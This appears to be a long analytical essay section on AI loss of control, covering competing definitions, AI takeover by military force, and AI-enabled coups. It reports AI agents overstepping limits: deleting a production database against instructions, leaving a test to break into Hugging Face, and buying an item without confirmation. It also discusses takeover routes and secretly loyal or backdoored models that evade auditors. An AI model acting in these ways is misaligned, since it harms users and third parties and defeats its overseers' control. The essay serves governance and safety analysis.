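The researchers wanted to place each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. Repairing the damage afterwards doesn't count towards persistence. For half of the scenarios they took estimates of economic damage from existing literature on the same or very similar events, and for the other half they made rough calculations of their own. They then converted dollars into a score:

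score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

On this logarithmic scale, one dollar of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion, the largest of the 12 estimates, scores 100, so each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The threshold for a serious event, $1.4 billion, scores about 62 (100 × 9.146 / 14.740, using the base-10 logarithms of $1.4 billion and $550 trillion). The largest estimate is nearly 400,000 times the threshold, but on a plot the threshold looks well over halfway to extinction.

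The threshold comes from a risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. It treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, which is about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of the assessment's economic thresholds. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, which would score 54.

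They use the threshold to distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event below the threshold that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
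- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios falls below the threshold. This is weak evidence because they selected works on the implications of future AI progress, which seldom discuss small accidents. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, which scores 71. No scenario scores between 62 and 71, so a threshold of $20 billion would fit the scenarios just as well.

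Their better argument is that the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, systemic risks have a significant impact on the EU market, and a few unwanted actions by a coding assistant can hardly have such an impact. But developers who sign the Code agree to assess the risk, and a small failure that does little damage can still be evidence of how large the risk is.

Another problem is that the plot gives every scenario the same score for severity and persistence. The scenarios gave too little detail for separate estimates of persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes, assuming that the two would be nearly equal for these scenarios. Severity and persistence could easily differ, for example if an AI system started an artillery exchange that killed 50,000 people and ended within an hour. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as high in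 severity and low in persistence, which would be a useful category, but no scenario with equal scores can belong to it.

The comfortable AI government from the previous section is the opposite case, because it is permanent but might make people richer. The formula gives no score to an event that costs nothing, because zero has no logarithm. The measure therefore fits destructive takeovers much better than peaceful ones. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope as too uncertain, and they invite others to replace their measure with a better one, perhaps based on health or wellbeing.

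### What control is

Chin and colleagues make the more basic complaint that people write about losing control without explaining what control is. They define it as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, so controlling AI systems matters only so far as it helps people do that. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They exclude goals that are certain to be met anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it.

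They give four conditions for being in control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. People also need a working control loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and starting again. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the capacity to react in time, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal and with each other.

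A city that relies on AI systems for its food supply could fail on any of the four. Its council might be unable to agree on who should get food first in a shortage. The software might report that empty warehouses are full. Orders might change too quickly for staff to correct mistakes, or a supplier's system might hold back stock to raise the supplier's profits. In each case the city loses control over whether its people eat, though none of the AI systems has gained control of the city or needs to be especially intelligent. Chin and colleagues think that such losses have long been possible, and that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

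The definition is useful for finding out what went wrong, but less useful for deciding when to raise an alarm, because by the same standard a drought or a rail strike also takes control away from people. Chin and colleagues distinguish levels of control, so a person can lose control over dinner and keep it over the rest of life. This helps a little, but a government would still have to decide which levels it cares about.

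Safety engineers have worked with a related idea for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that treats a whole organisation, including its people and machines, as a control system. Engineers write down safety constraints, the bounds the system must stay within. Control is lost when the system leaves those bounds, whatever the AI was trying to do. The method can find accidents in which every part worked as intended and the danger came from how the parts interacted. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked it out for a simple arrangement with one controller, and have not yet fully covered systems with many AI agents, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

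### Two real cases

In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data a service runs on, although its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues use the case to compare definitions and note that regaining control was simple. The second case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

| Definition | Deleted database, 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
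|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, read literally | Yes, the user could not reliably direct the agent | Yes, OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| The same, as Stix and colleagues read it | No | Only if the effect on the EU market was significant |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | No, if there was a clear way to stop the agents |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No | No, unless stopping the agents was extremely costly |
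| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| Degrees of Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, unless losses exceeded about $1.4 billion |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the user, no for humanity | Yes for the two companies, no for humanity |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, if "change nothing" was a safety constraint | Yes, if staying inside the test was a safety constraint |

Both cases count as loss of control under the definitions that ignore severity, and probably neither counts under those that require a lasting or very costly loss. No definition clearly includes the break-in but excludes the deletion, though most people would probably find the break-in more worrying. In the break-in, many agents acted together against a company that had no part in the test, while the coding agent damaged data that its user had given it access to.

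The problem is clearer in a third case that Stix and colleagues discuss. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest price for something, and it bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. On their scale this is a deviation, and the break-in is probably one too.

### What depends on the answer

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm, whether or not anyone calls the incident loss of control. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of secure storage. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights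 law. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

If a company had signed the Code and its agents broke into another firm, it would therefore have five days to report the breach if it was serious. The commitment to report covers a model's whole life, including development, so it would apply even though the agents were taking a test. Deleting a database might count as serious harm to property, which the company would have 15 days to report.

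The term matters more in California, because SB 53 lists loss of control as a type of incident that developers must report. A company that considers an event a mere malfunction has a reason to dispute whether the term applies.

A broad definition produces false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that if people hear "loss of control" every time a chatbot misbehaves, they will come to regard the whole idea as speculation. False alarms could also do direct harm. In the worst cases, Gruetzemacher would have governments shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential catastrophe. He warns that losing power infrastructure could affect the life-support equipment of enormous numbers of people. Such a shutdown would be unjustified if a coding agent had merely deleted a database, and he deliberately uses a definition that excludes such cases.

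A narrow definition of loss of control misses warnings. The Operator purchase showed that an assistant could skip a confirmation step. The break-in showed that agents could leave a test, communicate and attack a company together, which is much closer to what a takeover would require. A scale based on damage does not show this difference until the damage is very large. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and that people might lose control well before any harm appears. Kokotajlo's point of no return raises the same problem because it could pass without any damage.

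The Code partly addresses this through "near misses", situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers who sign it must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must include any relevant pattern of them when they report a serious incident. But a near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. If an agent tried to copy itself out of a developer's servers and failed, the EU's AI Office might not hear about it for months.

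An alternative is to grade events by what the AI system did. *Signals in the Noise* describes a scheme by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues with warning levels from 0 to 5. Chin and colleagues list deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation among its indicators. Such a scheme could rank the break-in far above the unwanted purchase, even if both did little damage. Governments could then collect reports under a broad definition and keep a narrow one, like that of the 2026 international report, for emergency powers. However, companies would have to report many trivial failures, and officials would have to read the reports.

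## Could AI systems defeat humanity by force?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face overcame one company's security, but to take over by force, AI systems would have to overcome armies or convince governments that they could. The best-known argument that this is possible is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and excludes subtle manipulation.

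He asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that can plan and do research as well as people can, and that these systems, for whatever reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity. He thinks anyone who expects such systems to win should already be worried, because almost nothing else on Earth could deliberately end civilisation.

Bostrom imagined systems with far more than human ability. Karnofsky finds that scenario convincing but doesn't think AI would need such ability to defeat humanity. His systems can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and their advantage is numbers. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that AI has no body, since people on another planet could also hire helpers, steer robots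 from a distance and make money by trading. But it assumes that so many copies could exist and would all be on the same side.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky bases his numbers on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain and other biological benchmarks. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that one training run produces the first human-level system around 2036, that the run takes 10^30 FLOP, and that each copy then needs 10^14 FLOP per second. He also assumes that the developer can go on using as much computing power as it used for training. The rest is division:

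copies for one year = training compute / (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

= 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 317 million

That is over 1,000 times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, so Karnofsky thinks they could quickly number in the billions.

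The assumptions are rough. At 2021 prices of about a dollar for 10^17 FLOP, the training run would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so computing has to get much cheaper first. A developer that had spent its whole budget renting computers for training also could not afford to run the copies, though it would probably find investors once it could show them a machine that does human work.

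The result depends on the compute needed to train the system divided by the compute needed to run a copy. Developers have been changing this ratio since 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that gets better results by using more inference compute (the compute used to run a model) on each problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, a developer can run a new model on only 1% as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise expects fewer simultaneous copies and more expensive early human-level systems.

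| Compute to run one copy | Copies for a year, after a 10^30 FLOP training run |
|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP per second (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 100 times as much | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 times as much | 317,000 |

The number of copies falls further if extra inference replaces some of the training, because a smaller training run leaves less hardware to reuse. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training. A developer who made that trade would have about 126,000 copies, or 1/2,500 of Karnofsky's estimate.

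*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from early 2025, called Karnofsky's scenario "much less plausible" if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 did in its most expensive setting, about $3,000 for one task on a reasoning test. But it also reported that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would be reversed in three years. The writer Gwern added in the comments that developers can use expensive runs to produce training data for the next model, which then reaches the same answers with much less searching. High running costs therefore seem more likely to delay the AI population Karnofsky describes than to prevent it. The delay could still be valuable because, as Ord notes, people might be able to study human-level systems, or demonstrate them to world leaders, while the systems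 still cost more than human workers.

A company's total inference compute doesn't show how much each copy of a model uses, because the total can be high either when each copy uses a lot or when the company runs many copies that each use little. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference used about four times as much compute as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. It notes that in 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

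Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) gives a more useful estimate. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so the daily output would match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Comparing tokens with the speed of human thought gives 80 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

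Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Multiplying this by the tokens used for an hour's work, and dividing by 3,600 seconds, gives between 3 and 170 trillion FLOP per second. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14, or 100 trillion, falls within this range, so it looks reasonable for the tasks that models could do in 2025. His training run is still a long way off, at 10,000 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Ord cites from an American executive order. The compute for a training run at that threshold would be enough to run only about 32,000 copies for a year at Karnofsky's rate.

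The estimate of millions of digital workers today is based on the hardware that serves customers, which performs about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 10^26 in ten days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 64, and 7 million workers would become more than 400 million if the compute per worker stayed the same. But running a factory or planning a campaign could take far more compute per hour than debugging a program. The evidence supports Karnofsky's claim that running copies takes very little compute compared with training. It also supports a workforce of millions for one company now, but hundreds of millions only if several trends continue.

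### What an army of copies would need

People could respond to a revolt by switching off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AI systems would first acquire an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run computers and factories. They might recruit people to rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to a human business. They might secretly use a company's data centre for their own work while making it appear to be doing the company's. Or they might make a deal with a government. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies could deter attack, as many small countries do. Karnofsky offers these as speculative examples, and the systems would still need weapons, a secure power supply, industry and a way to deal with nuclear-armed states. They could build what they needed or capture what people have built.

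Building weapons would be slow and hard to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* imagines an AI system that secretly rules one country through a human figurehead and has robots build more robots there. It guesses that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and accepts that other countries would probably attack if they could see the build-up. Capturing existing weapons would be quicker. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could break into other people's military equipment, or get people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. But this only works on equipment that software can operate, which rules out a 1970s tank that needs a crew to drive it. Militaries also keep critical computers off every network. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the University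 of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, political scientist Alex Weisiger sees no reliable way for even a very advanced AI to get across such an air gap.

AI systems can't run without electricity, so a month-long blackout that would be a disaster for a city would stop a data centre completely. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computers alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. AI systems that built their own sites would have to hide or defend power stations as well as computers. They might be safer staying in the data centres that people use, because governments would hesitate to bomb the computers that run their own banks and hospitals. Ord notes that inference is much easier to spread across many locations than training, so the copies would not all have to be in one place, but they might have to give up training better successors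 while the fighting lasted.

AI systems would also need industry that can replace their losses. Weisiger argues that advanced armies now have so much firepower that no valuable system survives long on the battlefield, and that the rate of resupply would therefore limit even an army with superhuman commanders. To do without human labour, AI systems would need automated mines, refineries, chip factories and repair crews. According to the robotic-infrastructure post, this automated industry would probably have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. If AI systems captured existing industry instead, they would also need its workers, and would have to keep them working through pay, deception or threats. Of Karnofsky's three kinds of defeat, enslaving people would therefore need the least automation and killing everyone would need the most, because AI systems would soon stop working if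 machines couldn't take over the maintenance.

Nuclear deterrence depends on three conditions, according to the blogger pimpale in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A country's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons must survive the first attack, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way that matters to it. An attacker has to remove at least one of these conditions. Weisiger thinks this is close to impossible for a state, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage.

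Deterrence might work less well against an AI system, because the system has no population to protect. Retaliation would have to destroy its computers, power and factories. If these were in Virginia or Guangdong, the United States or China would have to bomb its own territory. An AI system that built its own nuclear arsenal would have trouble hiding it, as with other weapons. Capturing an arsenal by hacking seems unlikely, and according to the robotic-infrastructure post, nuclear forces are too cautious to put AI in charge. But an AI system that already ruled a nuclear-armed country through a figurehead would have that country's weapons. It could then deter the other nuclear powers, but this would not defeat them, and it would still control only one country.

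### How much armed forces have automated

The more an army relies on software, the more of it an AI system could take over. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The US military uses a program called the Maven Smart System to combine data from many sensors and suggest targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

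AI has changed military command less than it has changed targeting. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of intent, and neither country can easily verify that the other is following it.

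A drone that finds its own target shows that software can do part of a soldier's job, but it is still carrying out its owner's attack, so it isn't evidence that software would choose to fight for itself. The evidence of AI systems doing things nobody wanted comes mostly from agents in tests, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and those agents had no weapons. Automation matters to a military takeover mainly because it removes people who could refuse to take part. Someone who wants to turn 10,000 crewed vehicles against their own government has to persuade or replace the crews, but a single software update might reach 10,000 uncrewed ones. Automation would also help a human leader rule without his soldiers' consent. But armies buy equipment from many makers, keep some of it offline and guard it from one another, so control of one country's drones would not bring control of another's.

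### Killing everyone is harder than ruling them

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and comparing the likely damage with what it would take to kill everyone. They did not examine whether AI would try to cause extinction.

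RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes to nuclear war they considered: a government brings AI into its nuclear decisions, AI deceives the people who make those decisions, or AI gains unauthorised control. Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people would be too numerous and scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all.

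The team could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but deliberately mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave none. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that AI's part in such a plan is unclear, since people could do the same without it.

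RAND concluded that an AI system would have to meet four conditions in all three scenarios. It would have to aim at extinction, because none of these outcomes could happen by accident. It would also have to control key physical systems, such as chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep running without people to maintain it, because the power stations would stop while some people were still alive. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

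The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario could be likely enough to worry any government without being conclusive, so failing to find a conclusive one is weak evidence of safety. The study also mostly examined one method at a time. The Sociable reports that the researchers acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

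For a military takeover, the more important objection is that a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group adds that once AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

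The comparison makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch had already been fighting for several days, and German troops were in the country, ready to occupy it. If people surrendered to a threat from an AI system with no troops, they could change their minds the next day. But the group is right that RAND's result has little bearing on takeover. Three of RAND's four requirements still apply with small changes. An AI system would need an aim that control serves, power over physical systems, and the ability to persuade and conceal. It would not need to meet the fourth, surviving without human maintainers, as long as it could keep them at work.

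### Wonder weapons and the limits of victory

Weisiger doubts that even a perfect military intelligence could win easily. He is writing about a country that develops artificial general intelligence before its rivals, but most of his reasons would also apply to an AI system fighting for itself. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so no strategy wins every time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception, and the attacking army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AI might find the best available strategy, but that strategy could still fail. Early systems would also probably have blind spots that an enemy could find.

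He is just as sceptical about "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms a whole country or sensors that reveal everything on a battlefield. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, but they have not disabled Ukrainian society. When drones became important in that war, both sides answered with jamming and ordinary netting. pimpale also reports that a new weapon may need slow and expensive physical experiments, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may not work properly outside the laboratory.

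The usual reply is that AI systems could develop better weapons. Hundreds of millions of copies working on weapons might produce several effective ones before their opponents could counter one. They would not have to discover new physics. pimpale argues that an early superintelligent system would probably start with technologies that people already expect within 20 to 50 years, because those are easier. People have foreseen weapons that far ahead before. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, about 30 years before anyone built one. Relying on foreseeable technologies makes the threat more believable, but it also gives people some idea of what to watch for. Also, copies can only speed up the parts of weapons research done on computers. If a prototype needs six months of field tests, a million more researchers may not shorten them much.

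AI systems might also win through speed. Weisiger accepts that drone swarms directed at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences, and that a well-prepared defence might then lose its advantages, but he expects the swarms to run short of drones before long. Ord reports an estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but points out that systems that become intelligent by thinking for longer could be slower than people.

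Karnofsky argues that many AI systems in many hands would not keep each other in check if they shared goals that differ from ours and worked together. The contest would then be between the total strength of AI and the total strength of humanity. This follows from his premise that the systems would share goals and cooperate, but that premise is doubtful. Systems trained in similar ways might have similar aims, or small differences between their aims might be enough to set them against each other.

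People are divided too. Suppose that in 2036 an American bloc and a Chinese bloc each believe the other will have human-level AI within a year. Both would have reason to use such AI for weapons, surveillance and mining, to cut corners on safety, and to build fortified research sites with their own power supply and a small, isolated staff. An AI system that turned on its owners could use one of these sites as a headquarters, already surrounded by missiles. The other bloc might at first welcome its rival's trouble.

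But the same rivalry would make a secret build-up dangerous for the AI system. Each bloc would watch the other's data centres and might attack them to avoid falling behind, and pimpale notes that advanced AI projects are currently quite vulnerable to physical attack and hacking. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. However, almost nobody would want to be ruled by a hostile machine, so Americans and Chinese would have a stronger reason to cooperate than the two sides in a civil war or most other wars, provided that they recognised the enemy in time.

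Even complete military victory might not bring political control. Weisiger points out that the United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan or Iraq, despite its military strength. He also doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and expects that suspicion of AI propaganda would strengthen resistance. These examples fit some kinds of takeover better than others. The United States wanted Afghans to run a friendly state, and it cared about its own casualties and public opinion at home. An AI system whose only goal was to keep people away from its data centres could demand much less of them, and might not care how long it took or how many people died.

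The difficulty returns if the system needs people to work for it. Conquered engineers can work slowly, lie about faults and cut cables, so a system that depends on them has to win their obedience. The United States failed to win that from Afghans in Afghanistan. To do without human workers, the system must first build or seize an economy that runs without them, while armed states are watching. That becomes easier as people automate factories, mines and power stations for their own reasons.

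## Does it count when people use AI to seize power?

An AI system that conquered people would need their labour until machines could do the work. Human rulers also depend on their followers. A general attempting a coup needs soldiers to seize the palace, officials to carry out his decrees and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by using AI systems in place of these people.

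### Why coups need helpers

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that his coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but that he could do little to stop the military from turning against him. The plotters needed the military's support to achieve much.

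More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an Oxford research centre. Some coups needed only a few battalions, because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Plotters often try to make success look inevitable, so that officers who oppose the coup see no point in resisting. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

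Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025, they described such AI as far beyond existing systems. It could also help a new ruler after a coup by replacing workers who went on strike and eventually even the supporters who put the ruler in power.

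### AI workforces loyal to a leader

A head of state or senior officer could replace people who might refuse his orders with AI systems that openly obey him. For a military coup, the armed forces would need to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, and he would need a say in whose orders the weapons follow. Heads of state have a respectable argument for having that say, since many are formally commanders-in-chief. In one of the report's invented scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers because of tensions with a rival power. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and nobody has to settle that until he gives an illegal order.

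A president could also remove checks on his power without robot soldiers. Cheap AI labour would let his government watch far more people and enforce minor laws only against opponents. If obedient software ran the electoral commission, there would be no officials to refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to divide control over autonomous weapons so that nobody commands enough of them to seize power. A different officer could control each group of weapons, or large operations could require several people's approval, possibly with a court able to veto the operation. A hard-coded off-switch would work regardless of how a neural network interpreted its orders. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a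 country's own citizens.

It is hard to specify what following the law means, because in a constitutional crisis the parties disagree about what the law is. Whoever the machines defer to then gains a great deal of power. If a supreme court today baselessly claimed the powers of president and parliament, the army would probably ignore it, but robots trained to accept every ruling would enforce the claim. The report offers no complete solution. It mainly recommends testing the systems on an enormous number of unusual cases before deploying them.

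### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its owner while it advances somebody else's interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that leaders of AI companies are best placed to create one. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI systems do the company's research, a chief executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to her. That model could make its successor loyal to her too, and years later an army might buy weapons designed by a later model in that line. Inspecting the weapons then might be too late, because AI systems loyal to her could have worked hard to make them pass.

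Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, gives another reason to worry about senior executives: their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. He also worries about foreign states and expects several of them to have people inside the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. A state might not need an insider. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who break in from outside and tamper with a model's training data.

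Researchers have already made simple versions of AI models with secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that hidden loyalties can be trained into openly available models so that auditors who see only the models' answers miss them. It also reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior is disturbing in a product, but it is far from plotting on that person's behalf.

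According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues classify hidden loyalties by what triggers them and how freely the model then acts. In the simplest kind, the attacker chooses a trigger that sets off one fixed action. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a drone that works normally in tests but fails to attack anything with enemy markings. In the most complex kind, the model continually assesses its situation and decides for itself how to help whoever it secretly serves. A password that made every drone obey one man would be the simple kind, but could be enough for a coup. Passing a loyalty down through several generations of models without auditors noticing would probably require the complex kind.

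Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would help auditors find hidden loyalties by giving them access to the inside of the model, its training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. They would also have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI does most of the work, to prevent hidden loyalties in the first place. Companies should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty added during training, which is when an executive would probably add it. Buying weapons from several makers gives some protection against such a loyalty, provided the makers don't all rely on one company's AI to design them.

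### Exclusive access to the best systems

A few executives or officials might instead keep the most capable AI systems for themselves. They would need a large lead over everyone else, which they could gain if rising costs drove rivals out, if AI sped up its own development at one company, or if a government merged all the leading projects. They would also have to keep the systems from their own colleagues, perhaps by citing security.

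The group could then have robots secretly build a private army, even if the state hadn't automated any of its own forces. If those forces already used autonomous weapons, the group could hack them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking would be especially attractive to foreign enemies, because it can give them control of a country's weapons as well as disable its defences. The group could also use AI in conventional politics, for example to win elections with targeted propaganda and find loopholes in the constitution.

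Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing access to AI as a remedy, more widely for some abilities than for others. They would make AI that is good at strategy public where possible, give AI that is good at hacking first to the people who secure critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee AI that can design weapons. They advise against a single national project unless other risks make it necessary, though they accept that one could reduce racing between companies and make theft harder.

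Sharing access to AI widely conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. In spring 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. Restricting a model like this keeps it from most attackers but also gives a few people abilities that others lack. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post from May 2026, argues that Mythos makes some coups more plausible because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. It describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's attempt to reduce that risk, as useful. *The coup that arrived early* goes further and suggests that the 2025 report had begun to look like a description of the present. This seems exaggerated, because disrupting a country's computers is much easier than governing it, and armies in 2026 still consisted mainly of people.

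### Would coups really become easier?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally good AI. A parliament, courts and opposition parties with their own AI could look for hidden loyalties, notice strange purchases and answer propaganda. The plotters need better AI than everyone else has. A lead of a few months may be enough if AI is improving extremely fast, but probably not if progress is gradual.

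Armed forces are also likely to be cautious about deploying autonomous weapons. Of the report's four kinds of coup with military AI, only the secret build-up of a private army could succeed before they had done so. The report argues that competition between countries will push armies to move faster, and that a plotter needs only a few battalions. But soldiers who would stand aside for a coup by their own officers might well resist one carried out by robots.

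A coup that uses AI to mislead soldiers may be possible sooner than one that uses it to replace them. Frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post from May 2026. In one scenario in the 2025 report, plotters hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. This would only work if officers trusted the adviser enough not to call one another to check, and armies could make it much harder by using several advisers from different companies.

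Hidden loyalties may also be easier to detect than to hide. Banerjee thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect detection to improve as well, but worry that auditors will have too little access, or weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

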